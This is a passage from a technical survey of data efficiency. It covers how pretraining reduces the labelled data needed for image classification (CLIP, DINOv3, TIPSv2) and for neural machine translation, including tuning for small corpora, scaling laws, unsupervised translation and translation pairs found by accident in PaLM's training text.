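The linear classifier also benefits from CLIP's pretraining, which cuts the ImageNet labels needed to match a ResNet-50's score about 80-fold, from 1.28 million to 16,000. The category names replace the remaining 16,000. SimCLRv2 needed slightly fewer labels, 12,811, without any outside images. Training on 300 times as many images therefore did little to improve label efficiency on this benchmark, beyond making the last few thousand labels unnecessary. CLIP's advantage is that the same network also works on many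 other datasets.

A model can classify images more accurately from category names alone than from one example per category. Radford and colleagues point out that a name specifies the category directly, whereas a single photograph usually shows several things without indicating which one matters. Their linear classifier ignored the names, so accuracy dropped when they switched from names to a few examples. People combine names and examples much better. When five people sorted photographs of cats and dogs into 37 breeds, their average accuracy rose from 54 to 76 percent after they saw one example per breed, and a second example barely improved it. Zero-shot CLIP scored 93.5 percent on the same photographs.

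### The strongest models since CLIP

Later models follow two main approaches. Google's SigLIP 2 and Meta's Perception Encoder learn from images paired with text, as CLIP does. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports using 5.4 billion pairs and processing 86 billion images, counting repeats. Meta's DINO models learn from images alone. The latest, described in *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), was trained mainly on 1.7 billion images selected from about 17 billion on Instagram. Its predecessor, introduced in *DINOv2* (2023), used about 142 million, according to *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026). A newer Google model, described in *TIPSv2* (2026), combines both approaches and used only 116 million images.

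The last column below gives the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the fixed network's outputs with all of ImageNet's labels.

| Year | Model | Distinct pretraining images | Zero-shot accuracy | Accuracy with all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | CLIP | 400 million | 75.5 | 84.3 |
| 2023 | DINOv2 | 142 million | 81.6 | 87.3 |
| 2025 | SigLIP 2 | 10 billion | 85.0 | 89.1 |
| 2025 | Perception Encoder | 5.4 billion | 85.4 | 89.3 |
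| 2025 | DINOv3 | 1.7 billion | 82.3 | 88.4 |
| 2026 | TIPSv2 | 116 million | 80.7 | 86.8 |

CLIP's 75.5 percent is for a version that takes smaller images than the one that scored 76.2 percent. The DINO models' zero-shot scores come from smaller versions of those models. Researchers later added a text encoder to these versions, using captioned images that aren't counted in the table.

ImageNet scores have nearly stopped rising. In Bolya and colleagues' comparison, the highest zero-shot accuracy is still 86.3 percent, from CoCa, a 2022 Google model trained on 4.8 billion images. They note that CoCa's training data was probably tuned for ImageNet. DINOv3 used 12 times as many images and six times as many parameters as DINOv2, but gained only 1.1 points on ImageNet with all the labels. It gained almost 13 points on ObjectNet, a set of deliberately difficult photographs, so a threshold on ImageNet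 doesn't reflect most of the improvement.

The DINOv3 data also came partly from ImageNet. A tenth of the training steps used only ImageNet's training images, without their labels. With a million steps of 4,096 images each, that comes to about 320 passes through those images.

TIPSv2 beat CLIP by about 5 points with 116 million distinct images, fewer than a third as many as CLIP used. Its training schedule works out to about 770 million images processed, a seventeenth of CLIP's total. However, other pretrained models, including Google's Gemini, wrote many of the captions, and the 116 million figure excludes the data used to train those models. Distillation raises a similar counting problem. The model in *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)* (2026) learned to imitate SigLIP 2, DINOv3 and a third network, and one version reached 82.0 percent zero-shot. A full count of its data would include the data used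 to train those three networks.

### The effect of better-chosen data

Unlike most benchmarks, *DataComp* (2023) fixes the training method and lets participants choose the data. They select from 12.8 billion image-text pairs collected from the web, or bring in their own, and standard code trains a CLIP model on their selection and tests it on 38 datasets. A model trained on the organisers' best selection, DataComp-1B, reached 79.2 percent zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. OpenAI's CLIP had scored 75.5 percent with the same network, training procedure and amount of computation, so the new data removed about 15 percent of the errors.

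Tucker and colleagues would call this a performance effect. DataComp-1B has over a billion image-text pairs, compared with CLIP's 400 million, so some of the gain may come from training on more distinct images and repeating each one less often.

Bolya and colleagues instead kept a set of 2.3 billion pairs and the computing budget fixed while they improved the training method. Five changes, including larger batches and a different optimiser, together added 2.1 points on ImageNet and 5 points to the average over six tests that included harder variants of ImageNet. The researchers conclude that ImageNet accuracy depends more on the data, while accuracy on unusual images can also improve through better training.

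Siméoni and colleagues compared pretraining on raw and curated data, with equally long training runs. With all of ImageNet's labels, accuracy was 84.8 percent after pretraining on their raw Instagram pool and 87.2 percent with their curated mix. On a dataset of plant and animal species, accuracy was 70.1 percent with the raw pool and 87.0 percent with the curated mix. The curation included finding images similar to those in existing datasets and adding some of those datasets. The gain therefore comes partly from training on images closer to the tests and partly from a more balanced or varied collection.

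Better-chosen images follow the f(a·d) pattern, but they have to be chosen from a much larger pool, so choosing them doesn't reduce the number of images that somebody has to collect.

### Pretraining as a multiplier

*Scaling Laws for Transfer*, the earlier study of English and Python, expresses the value of pretraining in units of task data. Hernandez and colleagues trained models of many sizes on different amounts of Python, with and without pretraining. For each pretrained model, they estimated how much extra Python a model of the same size trained from scratch would have needed to do equally well, which they call the effective data transferred.

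When Python was scarce, a simple formula fitted the results:

T = k · F^α · N^β

T is the effective data transferred and F is the amount of Python used in fine-tuning, both in characters. N is the number of parameters. For transfer from English to Python, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. The multiplier on the small dataset is (F + T)/F.

Take a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python. The formula gives

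T = 19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38 ≈ 142 million characters

so the multiplier is about 475, roughly half the measured value given earlier. With a model ten times larger, the calculated multiplier rises to about 1,100. For the original model, replacing half of the English with code in other programming languages raises it to about 1,800, because that code is much more like Python.

The English text might have contained some Python, which could have explained the benefit. Without fine-tuning, the larger models did about as well as if they had trained on an amount of Python equal to 0.3 percent of the text. Hernandez and colleagues therefore mixed in another 0.3 percent. If Python already in the text explained the result, the effective amount of Python should have doubled. It rose 4.5-fold, so most of the benefit came from something other than Python.

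These measurements cover only text and code. Hernandez and colleagues say they don't know whether the formula holds for other pairs of datasets or for supervised learning, so the coefficients can't be applied to ImageNet, though the idea of a data multiplier roughly can. With CLIP's pretraining, 16,000 labelled images give the same score as 1.28 million without it, a multiplier of 80. The pretraining used about 300 outside images for each ImageNet image it replaced. This comparison is loose because the two networks differ, whereas Hernandez and colleagues compared models of the same size and type.

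They also left out how the benefit depends on the amount of pretraining data. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) adds this, again as a formula for the loss:

loss = (A·P^(−a) + G) · F^(−b) + E

P is the amount of pretraining data, F the amount of fine-tuning data, and E the loss that no amount of data can remove. As P grows, the term in brackets shrinks towards G, which the paper calls the transfer gap. If G is above zero, even unlimited pretraining leaves some loss that only fine-tuning data can reduce. A large gap means the pretraining data is a poor substitute for examples of the task.

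### The growth of training sets

Among 55 notable vision systems up to 2022, the number of distinct training images grew by about 23 percent a year. From 1998 to 2016, about a third of the systems used either ImageNet or the digit collection MNIST, and no training set was larger than ImageNet. A few far larger sets then appeared, including a Google collection of 3 billion images. Such trends depend on which systems count as notable. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, a system can count as notable in the current version of Epoch AI's database simply because it cost more than $1 million to train, which favours systems with large training sets.

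The largest training sets have grown faster than the average. The number of distinct images rose nearly 8,000-fold, from 1.28 million for AlexNet in 2012 to 10 billion for SigLIP 2 in 2025, doubling about once a year. Over part of that period, the number of labels needed to match a ResNet-50 fell a hundredfold and then to zero.

The growth in total data doesn't show that newer methods learn less from each image. Developers used more images to get higher scores and networks that work on many tasks, not to match an old score. Researchers would have to measure learning curves for models like CLIP from different years to find how the total data needed for a fixed score has changed. TIPSv2's figures suggest that the number of images needed has fallen since 2021, but its borrowed captions make the size of the drop impossible to judge.

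### Test images in the pretraining data

A collection of hundreds of millions of web images may include some of ImageNet's test images, since those came from the web too. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data for copies and near-copies of test images from 35 datasets. They found none from nine of the datasets. The median overlap was 2.2 percent of the test images, and the mean was 3.2 percent.

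Copies of test images in the training set had little effect on accuracy. Accuracy on the whole test set rarely differed by more than 0.1 points from accuracy on the images with no detected copy. The largest difference was 0.6 points, on a dataset of bird species with 12 percent overlap. In a test of recognising the country where a photograph was taken, more than a fifth of the images had copies, but accuracy rose by only 0.2 points. The texts accompanying the copies often didn't mention the location, so training on them helped little.

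The researchers couldn't check how many copies their detector missed among 400 million images. The images with copies may also be easier or harder than the rest, which could hide any effect of the copies on scores. In one video dataset, many of the supposed copies were black frames between scenes.

Pretraining images that resemble the test images can help even if they aren't copies. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) describes an experiment that started with about 200 million web images, with duplicates already removed. Removing the images most similar to a test set and retraining CLIP lowered its accuracy more than removing dissimilar or random images did. Some loss is expected, because the images most similar to a photograph of a goldfish are mostly other photographs of goldfish. But the result confirms that the benefit of a huge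 collection depends partly on its having images that resemble those in the task.

### Fewer examples, or the same examples earlier

Pretraining on outside data clearly counts as data efficiency for a user like the hospital in the earlier example, which does not have to collect the 400 million pairs. Many people can also reuse the same pretraining. If every task saved as many labelled images as ImageNet does, the total saved would reach 400 million after about 300 tasks. A web image with its text costs far less than a labelled photograph, so the savings would cover the cost of the pairs even sooner.

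Radford and colleagues largely agree with the opposing view, that pretraining only moves the examples to an earlier stage. They write that CLIP "does not address the poor data efficiency of deep learning" and instead compensates with a source of training data that can grow to hundreds of millions of examples. Their best evidence is that zero-shot CLIP scored 88 percent on MNIST's handwritten digits, less than a simple linear classifier trained on the raw pixels. They searched CLIP's training data and found almost no images that looked like MNIST digits. CLIP was also weak at counting objects and recognising tumours.

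In the Python experiments, pretraining on English text helped even after the researchers accounted for stray code in it, which shows that pretraining can do more than supply examples of the task. But code in other programming languages helped more, and CLIP did badly where its training set contained little relevant data.

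## Neural translation from small parallel corpora

Training a translation system on only a small parallel corpus is the equivalent of training an image classifier on 50 photographs per category. The experiments below measure corpus size in distinct sentence pairs, or in the English words in those pairs. Many use transcripts of TED talks, which average about 20 English words per sentence, so 100,000 words is about 5,000 pairs.

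### Phrase-based and neural systems

Most leading translation systems were phrase-based until neural networks replaced them around 2016. A phrase-based system matches words across the training pairs and builds a table of short phrases with their possible translations. To translate a new sentence, it looks up the sentence's phrases in the table and searches for the combination and order of translations that scores best. Part of the score comes from a language model, which estimates how natural the result is in the target language and can also learn from monolingual text.

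A neural system has no phrase table. A single network estimates the probability of a translation y of a sentence x, one word or piece of a word at a time:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

Training adjusts the network so that the human translations get high probabilities. In 2017 the network was usually a recurrent neural network (RNN), which processes a sentence word by word. The Transformer, published that year, has largely replaced RNNs.

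### The crossover in 2017

In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) trained neural and phrase-based English-to-Spanish systems on increasing amounts of WMT data, starting with 1/1024 of the corpus and doubling until they reached all 386 million English words. They also tested a second phrase-based system whose language model had trained on an additional 2 billion words. The table gives the BLEU scores for six of the eleven sizes.

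| English words in the parallel corpus | Phrase-based | Phrase-based, large language model | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 16.4 | 21.8 | 1.6 |
| 3 million | 21.2 | 26.2 | 14.7 |
| 12 million | 23.5 | 27.9 | 22.4 |
| 24 million | 24.7 | 28.6 | 25.7 |
| 96 million | 26.9 | 29.6 | 29.2 |
| 386 million | 28.6 | 30.4 | 31.1 |

The neural system overtook the plain phrase-based system at about 15 million words of training data, or very roughly 750,000 sentence pairs. It needed between 96 and 193 million words to overtake the phrase-based system with the large language model.

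How much data the neural system needs relative to the plain phrase-based system depends on the target score, because their curves cross. The neural system needed about eight times as much parallel text to reach 18 BLEU, but only a fifth as much to reach 28.6.

With the smallest corpus, the neural system produced fluent Spanish unrelated to the input. It translated a headline about a Republican strategy against Obama's re-election as a phrase about a coordinating body and self-determination. The translations became respectable once the corpus reached about 6 million words.

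Word count is also a crude measure of how useful a corpus is. In a separate German-to-English experiment, Koehn and Knowles trained a neural system on 3 million words of text from software projects, and it scored 42.1 BLEU on other text of the same kind. When they added about 157 million words of law, medicine, film subtitles and translations of the Koran, the score fell to 35.3. The phrase-based system's score rose from 39.8 to 44.7 with the same added text.

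### Settings made for large corpora

Sennrich and Zhang (2019), in *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, argued that neural systems did badly on small corpora largely because researchers used settings chosen for large ones. They trained German-to-English systems on 159,000 sentence pairs from TED talks, then repeatedly halved the corpus, down to 5,000 pairs. Their baseline was an RNN that mostly followed Koehn and Knowles's settings. The table shows how BLEU changed as they added improvements one by one.

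| System | 5,000 pairs | 159,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 15.9 | 26.6 |
| Neural baseline | 0.0 | 25.7 |
| Standard improvements, such as dropout and a deeper network | 7.2 | 31.9 |
| Smaller subword vocabulary | 12.1 | – |
| Smaller batches | 12.4 | 32.0 |
| Stronger dropout, including of whole words | 15.9 | 33.6 |
| Tuned learning rate, depth and label smoothing | 16.6 | 32.8 |

The subword vocabulary is the list of word pieces from which the system builds words. If the list is long, many pieces occur too rarely in 5,000 sentence pairs for the network to learn how to use them. Cutting the list from 14,000 to 2,000 pieces makes the pieces shorter and more common. Stronger dropout meant switching off half of the units instead of a fifth, and leaving out 30 percent of the words at random. Label smoothing trains the network to be slightly less than certain of each correct word.

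The settings in the last row were the best for 5,000 pairs but lowered the score on the full corpus by 0.8 points. Even so, the neural system with these settings beat the phrase-based one at every size tested. The crossover therefore lies at or below 100,000 words, compared with the 15 million that Koehn and Knowles found.

The phrase-based system in this comparison had no additional monolingual text. A large language model added 5.4 points on Koehn and Knowles's smallest corpus, so a phrase-based system with such a model would probably still have outscored the neural system with 5,000 pairs. Sennrich and Zhang note that monolingual text can help neural systems too.

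They also applied the same settings, without retuning, to about 94,000 Korean-English pairs. The baseline scored 2.9 BLEU, the phrase-based system 6.6 and the tuned neural system 10.4. An earlier Transformer had scored 6.0 on this dataset.

### The data multiplier between the two papers

Koehn and Knowles's neural system reached 25.7 BLEU with 24.1 million words of training data. Sennrich and Zhang's baseline got the same score with 3.2 million. Interpolating between their results suggests that their tuned system would need only about 500,000 words, or 25,000 sentence pairs, to match it. Koehn and Knowles's system therefore used about 49 times as much data as the tuned system would need.

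Only a factor of 6.5 out of the 49 measures a gain in data efficiency, because it compares the untuned and tuned systems on the same test. The remaining factor of 7.5 is the difference between the two untuned systems, which used similar settings on different languages and tests. Phrase-based systems reach 24.9 BLEU on the TED test with about one-sixteenth as many words as in the English-Spanish experiment, which confirms that the TED test is easier.

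BLEU scores can differ widely even between tests from a single source. Meoli and Wdowiak (2026), in *Climbing the Ladder*, trained a system to translate from Sicilian to English and tested it on two sets of sentences from the same literary journal. It scored 33 on 1,000 randomly drawn pairs and 57 on 121 hand-picked ones, and differences in how they computed BLEU explain less than a point of the gap. Learning curves also transfer poorly between language pairs. According to *Scaling Laws of Decoder-Only Models on the Multilingual Machine Translation Task* (2024), a curve fitted to English-French translation can't realistically predict English-German results.

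The multiplier from tuning also depends on the threshold. At 18.5 BLEU, it is about 12 instead of 6.5.

### The Transformer on small corpora

Araabi and Monz (2020), in *Optimizing Transformer for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, repeated this experiment with Transformers on nearly the same TED data and the same test sentences. With the standard settings, a Transformer scored 8.3 BLEU with 5,000 sentence pairs and 32.1 with 165,000. Tuning the settings separately for each corpus size raised the scores to 14.3 and 35.2. The larger version of the Transformer scored no higher than 5.5, even with the full corpus.

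Some of Sennrich and Zhang's advice did not carry over to the Transformer. Reducing the subword vocabulary, which had added 4.9 points to the RNN, added only 0.6, and small batches didn't help. But Lankford and Afli (2024), in *Transformers for Low-Resource Languages*, report that the choice of subword vocabulary mattered most when they tuned Transformers for English and Irish. It is hard to know in advance which settings matter for a new language.

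The next table gives the number of sentence pairs each system needs to reach two thresholds on the TED test, interpolated from the results of Sennrich and Zhang and of Araabi and Monz.

| System | Pairs for 18.5 BLEU | Pairs for 25.7 BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 11,000 | 110,000 |
| RNN, untuned | 80,000 | 159,000 |
| RNN, tuned | 7,000 | 25,000 |
| Transformer, standard settings | 24,000 | 57,000 |
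| Transformer, tuned | 10,000 | 26,000 |

The untuned Transformer needs far fewer pairs than the untuned RNN, but tuning both models removes this advantage. When Araabi and Monz retrained the tuned RNN on their own data, the tuned Transformer beat it only when trained on more than 20,000 pairs. To reach 32.8 BLEU, the tuned RNN's score on the full corpus, the RNN needs about 1.6 times as many pairs as the Transformer.

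### Scaling laws for translation data

Gordon, Duh and Kaplan (2021), in *Data and Parameter Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, looked for a formula that would predict a system's performance from its size and the amount of training data. They trained Transformers with between 400,000 and 56 million parameters on subsets of WMT data and film subtitles, ranging from about 40,000 to 50 million lines. The following formula fitted the loss, which is the log-perplexity of the correct translation:

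L = [(N₀/N)^(αₙ/α_d) + D₀/D]^(α_d)

N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. The fit determines the other constants. For a large enough network, the first term is negligible and the formula becomes a power law, L = (D₀/D)^(α_d). The exponent α_d was 0.35 for German-English, 0.38 for Russian-English and 0.43 for Chinese-English, so doubling the data cuts the loss by 22 to 26 percent. BLEU rose roughly exponentially as the loss fell.

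With a subword vocabulary of 30,000 pieces, the power law did not hold below about 40,000 sentence pairs. The loss got stuck at 7.8, worse than the roughly 7 that a model gets by predicting from word frequencies alone. With 2,000 pieces, the power law held. This may explain why Koehn and Knowles's curve looked so bad on small corpora, though their settings differed in other ways too.

Assuming that human translation costs 10 cents a word, Gordon and colleagues also predicted that spending about $60,000 to double the Tagalog-English or Swahili-English corpus, each with fewer than 50,000 pairs, would add 10 to 15 BLEU. At that price, the text needed to reach 25.7 BLEU on the TED test would cost about $320,000 with Sennrich and Zhang's untuned system and $50,000 with the tuned one.

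Bansal and colleagues, who found an exponent of 0.285 for three different designs, used a slightly different formula:

L = α(1/D + C)^p

D is the number of sentence pairs in millions, p is the exponent, and C reflects the network's limited capacity. When 1/D is much larger than C, the curve is an ordinary power law. Once 1/D is much smaller than C, more data barely reduces the loss, and only a larger network can lower it much further.

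Take their comparison of a Transformer with a hybrid in which an LSTM, a kind of RNN, produces the translation. The fitted α is 1.969 for the Transformer and 2.011 for the hybrid. While data is the bottleneck, the hybrid needs

(2.011/1.969)^(1/0.285) ≈ 1.08

times as much data, or 8 percent more, to reach any given loss. Bansal and colleagues conclude that a slightly worse design can often be a reasonable choice if it has other advantages, because extra data makes up for it.

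The capacity terms, 0.057 for the Transformer and 0.078 for the hybrid, make this less true for large corpora. Setting the two losses equal gives

1/D_hybrid + 0.078 = (1/D_Transformer + 0.057)/1.08

The hybrid needs about 1.1 million pairs to match a Transformer trained on 1 million, and about 15 million to match one trained on 10 million. If the Transformer is trained on more than 37 million pairs, the equation has no solution, so no amount of data would let a hybrid of this size match it.

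The same calculation applies to other changes that Bansal and colleagues tested. The random errors they tested included altered characters, deleted words and sentences paired with the wrong translation.

| Change | Extra data needed while data is the bottleneck | Corpus size above which extra data can't make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM instead of a Transformer for producing the translation | 8 percent | 37 million pairs |
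| Random errors in the source sentences | 50 percent | 27 million pairs |
| Random errors in the translations | 220 percent | 1 million pairs |
| Unfiltered instead of filtered web text | 80 percent | none |

A modest amount of extra data can therefore offset a small change in design or errors in the source sentences, at least for small corpora. Errors in the translations do much more harm. According to the fitted constants, a network trained on about a million clean pairs reaches a lower loss than it could with any number of pairs whose translations contain such errors.

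As with images, filtering doesn't reduce the number of pairs somebody has to collect. The filter in the table kept about 300 million of 750 million pairs, and each pair it kept was worth about 1.8 unfiltered ones. The filtered set was therefore worth about 540 million unfiltered pairs, less than the full 750 million. When data is the bottleneck, it is better to train on everything, although this takes more computation.

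The 8 percent difference between designs is tiny compared with the 6.5-fold saving that Sennrich and Zhang got mainly from better settings. But the hybrid still used a Transformer to encode the source sentence, so a full RNN might have done worse.

### Is there a halving time for sentence pairs?

No series of papers supports a halving time for the training data needed. The closest evidence is the table for the TED test, where the sentence pairs needed for 25.7 BLEU fell from 159,000 with the 2017 settings to 25,000 with the tuned RNN of 2019, then stayed about the same with the tuned Transformer of 2020. Read as a trend, the number of pairs needed halved every nine months for two years and then stopped falling.

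Even the first part isn't really a trend in methods, because the main techniques that Sennrich and Zhang added, including dropout, label smoothing and the deeper RNN design, all came from papers published in 2017 or earlier. A careful researcher could probably have achieved much of the saving in 2017. The size of the saving also depends on the starting point, since the older phrase-based system needed only 110,000 pairs.

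Scores on the full TED corpus, where the number of pairs stays fixed, form a longer series. Sennrich and Zhang list results that rise from 21.8 BLEU in 2016 to their own 35.3 in 2019. In *Bi-SimCut*, Gao, He and colleagues (2022) reached 38.4 without additional data. They trained one network to translate first in both directions and then in only one, penalising it if its predictions changed when parts of the input were missing.

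These scores measure a gain in performance, and converting that gain into data savings requires a learning curve. Near the full corpus, doubling the data adds 2.0 points for Sennrich and Zhang's RNN and 3.3 for Araabi and Monz's Transformer. At those rates, the 3.1 points gained between 2019 and 2022 would be equivalent to having two to three times as much data, which implies that the data needed halves every two to three years. This estimate relies on a single pair of scores, and it assumes that both papers computed BLEU in the same way and that the curves continue beyond 160,000 sentence pairs.

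Progress on this kind of benchmark seems to have slowed since. *R-Drop* (2021) runs each sentence through the network twice with different random dropout and penalises differences between the outputs. This raised scores by more than 2 points on average across eight translation tasks with about 170,000 pairs each. *Layer-wise Regularized Dropout for Neural Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to the network's inner layers and raised the average by another 0.7 points, to 35.35.

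A proper measurement would take fairly little compute. Gordon and colleagues could estimate their exponents to within 0.03 from about 3 to 6 percent of the data, so researchers would not have to train every old system on a huge corpus. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) uses a suitable design, with 63 English-to-German training runs that combine three corpus sizes, seven levels of data quality and three repetitions. Replacing the quality levels with tuned methods from different years would show how long it takes for the required number of sentence pairs to halve.

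### Work from 2025 and 2026

*Get away with less* (2026) argues that people who build a parallel corpus for a language with little data should choose the source sentences carefully, and compares sentences by length and by grammatical features such as subordinate clauses. Unlike filtering, choosing sentences before translation could reduce the number of pairs people have to produce.

Many other recent papers start from pretrained networks, so their counts of sentence pairs leave out most of the training data. One of them, *NSL-MT* (2025), reports a fivefold data multiplier for three African languages.

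Experiments on Sicilian compare training from scratch with using a pretrained network. Meoli and Wdowiak had 27,386 Sicilian-English pairs, more than half of them selected from web text. They trained a small Transformer from scratch, following Sennrich and Zhang's recommendations, and it scored 8.5 BLEU, compared with 5.2 for copying the Sicilian text unchanged. Splitting words at Sicilian grammatical endings and standardising the spelling raised the score to 10.9, still far below the 24 BLEU that tuned systems reach with 20,000 German TED pairs. A pretrained multilingual network that had already learned some Sicilian from the web scored 29.0 before any further training and 31.3 after training on the 27,386 pairs. The two kinds of system were scored slightly differently, but not by enough to explain the gap.

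## Translation with few or no sentence pairs

The pretrained network in the Sicilian experiments could translate before the researchers gave it any sentence pairs. An unsupervised translation system trains only on monolingual text in each language, with no sentence pairs.

### How a system learns without pairs

Kim, Graça and Ney (2020), in *When and Why is Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Useless?*, describe the usual method. For German and English, it works as follows:

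1. The program gives each word a list of numbers, called an embedding, based on the words that tend to appear around it. It does this separately for each language and then lines up the two sets, so that "Hund" ends up close to "dog". Words with the same spelling in both languages, such as many names, can provide the starting point.
2. The network trains on denoising. It receives a sentence with some words missing or out of order and learns to restore the original. This teaches it the word order of each language, without which it would translate word by word.
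3. The network translates real German sentences into English, badly at first, and trains to turn this English back into the original German. It does the same starting from real English sentences. As its translations improve, so does the material it trains on, and the cycle repeats many times.

The last step is back-translation. It works because the network always learns to produce real sentences, even though its input is faulty.

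Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2019), in *An Effective Approach to Unsupervised Machine Translation*, started training with a phrase-based system instead of denoising. For each phrase, they took the 100 phrases in the other language with the closest embeddings and used a formula much like SimCLR's to give closer phrases higher translation probabilities. A system that relies on embeddings alone tends to mix up names that appear in similar contexts. An earlier one had translated "Sunday Telegraph" as "The Times of London", so Artetxe and colleagues also favoured candidates with similar spelling. They tuned their system partly by translating text into the other language and back and comparing the result with the original, which requires no reference translations.

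The phrase-based system then produced the first training data for two neural networks, one for each translation direction. Over 60 rounds of a million sentences each, the networks gradually took over the back-translation. This raised the English-to-German score from 15.8 to 22.5 BLEU.

### Matching the winner from 2014

Artetxe and colleagues' system, trained without sentence pairs, scored 21.1 BLEU on English-to-German translation, slightly above the 20.6 scored by the winner of the 2014 WMT competition. The parallel corpus for this task has roughly 5 million sentence pairs. The unsupervised system trained on news articles from 2007 to 2013, with 1.6 billion words in German and 2.1 billion in English. That is about 15 times as much text as the parallel corpus, although the 2014 winner probably also used monolingual text for its language model.

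The unsupervised system did not reach the winning score in the other directions. The table gives two BLEU scores for the same translations because researchers commonly used software that splits text into words differently from the official scoring. The winners' scores were calculated with the official method.

| Direction | Unsupervised, common scoring | Unsupervised, official scoring | 2014 winner |
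|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 22.5 | 21.2 | 20.6 |
| German to English | 27.0 | 26.4 | 29.0 |
| English to French | 36.2 | 33.6 | 35.8 |
| French to English | 33.5 | 33.2 | 35.0 |

The official English-to-German score is 21.2 on the full test and 21.1 on the slightly different version used in the competition. For English to French, whether the system seems to beat the winner depends on the scoring method.

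Unsupervised systems had improved quickly. On the English-to-German test, an early neural system had scored 6.6 with the common scoring, and the phrase-based system in *Unsupervised Statistical Machine Translation* (2018) scored 14.1. The paper made all its design choices on Spanish and English, so it used no German or French sentence pairs even for development. This avoided the problem of uncounted validation labels, which affected many image experiments.

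### Distant languages and mismatched text

German, French and English are closely related, and there are plenty of sentence pairs for translating between them. Kim and colleagues tested the method on harder cases, starting from a language model pretrained on both languages. The table gives BLEU scores for translation into English. The supervised systems used all the available pairs, and the semi-supervised ones also used back-translated text.

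| Source language | Unsupervised | Supervised | Semi-supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 23.8 | 39.5 | 43.6 |
| Russian | 12.0 | 29.1 | 30.8 |
| Chinese | 1.5 | 26.2 | 25.9 |
| Kazakh | 2.0 | 10.3 | 12.5 |
| Gujarati | 0.6 | 9.9 | 14.2 |

The method failed completely for Chinese, Kazakh and Gujarati, which differ from English in alphabet, grammar and word order. Kazakh and Gujarati also have few sentence pairs, so people would want an unsupervised system for them.

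The monolingual texts in the two languages also have to cover similar topics. When Kim and colleagues kept the English news but replaced the German news with United Nations documents, the German-to-English score fell from 23.3 to 11.5 BLEU. Chinese-to-English translation scored 5.4 BLEU with 1.7 million Chinese sentences of online news from 2008 to 2018, but only 1.5 with 28.6 million sentences from older newspapers. The English text in both cases was online news from 2014 to 2017.

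Some errors come from the method itself. A weaker German system translated a headline about four maps of Munich as one about eight things and "Austrailia". Different numbers appear in much the same contexts, as do different place names, so monolingual text gives little indication of which German number or place name matches which English one. Back-translation doesn't correct such errors, because a network that consistently swaps four and eight can still recover the original sentence.

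For German, a semi-supervised system with 50,000 sentence pairs did better than the unsupervised one, which had 100 million sentences in each language. An ordinary supervised system needed 100,000 pairs to beat the unsupervised one, so the effective data transferred from the monolingual text was less than 100,000 pairs. With only 5 million sentences per language, the unsupervised system scored almost as high.

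These figures make the victory over the 2014 winner less impressive. If the two unsupervised German systems were about equally good, a 2020 Transformer would have needed only around 100,000 sentence pairs to match the winner. Better supervised training would then account for most of the saving from 5 million pairs, and monolingual text would replace only the last 100,000. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different test sentences.

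### Five examples and 30 million accidental pairs

Large language models can translate even though nobody deliberately trained them on translations. In few-shot translation, the prompt contains a few example translations followed by the sentence to translate, and the model's parameters stay fixed. With five examples in the prompt, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, averaged 40.6 BLEU translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English. On the same set of Wikipedia sentences, a Transformer trained on 41 million WMT sentence pairs scored 42.0 translating French into English.

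The five examples understate how much translation data PaLM used, because its training text also contained millions of translations. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, searched the 780 billion tokens of that text, using one program to find passages in two languages and another to match sentences with the same meaning. They found over 30 million sentence pairs between English and 44 other languages, including thousands for even the rarest. The true number of translations is higher, because they didn't look for pairs without English or for translated phrases shorter than a sentence.

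The accidental pairs were nearly as useful as a purpose-built corpus. Briakou and colleagues trained an ordinary Transformer on 3.3 million of the French-English pairs, and it scored 37.3 BLEU. One trained on the same number of WMT pairs scored 38.1.

Researchers trained smaller versions of PaLM with and without translated sentence pairs to find out how much a language model depends on them. For the versions without pairs, they replaced passages containing translations, which made up only 0.5 percent of the training text, with other bilingual text. The table gives average BLEU scores for translation from the same four languages into English.

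| Training text | 1 billion parameters, no examples | 1 billion, five examples | 8 billion, no examples | 8 billion, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 12.5 | 14.8 | 24.0 | 30.4 |
| Without translations | 5.1 | 8.9 | 22.2 | 27.4 |
| Without any bilingual passages | 3.9 | 6.1 | 22.4 | 25.9 |

The smaller model's score without examples fell by more than half, but the larger model's fell by less than a tenth. Even when trained on almost no text in other languages, the larger model scored 17.3 without examples, though only because it could translate from languages written in the Latin alphabet. Larger models seem better at using weak evidence, such as words that resemble English ones and the few foreign passages that the filters missed.

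Nobody repeated the experiment with the full PaLM, which may depend even less on the accidental pairs, or hardly at all. But a count of five sentence pairs is clearly too low, because PaLM trained on almost as many pairs as the 36 million in the WMT-14 English-French corpus, though PaLM's pairs were spread over many languages.

### ALMA and its 58,000 pairs

Smaller language models needed more help with translation. In *A Paradigm Shift in Machine Translation*, Xu, Kim and colleagues (2023) first tested how many sentence pairs such a model can use. They trained LLaMA-2, an open 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, on between 10,000 and 20 million English-Russian pairs. They measured quality with BLEU and with COMET, a neural network trained to predict human ratings of translations.

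LLaMA-2's COMET scores were highest after training on 10,000 or 100,000 pairs, and fell with 5 or 20 million. With 20 million pairs, it did no better than a network of the same design trained from scratch, without pretraining. Xu and colleagues think the many pairs overwrote what the model had learned about Russian in pretraining. MPT, a model of the same size that was initially worse at translation, kept improving as the number of pairs grew.

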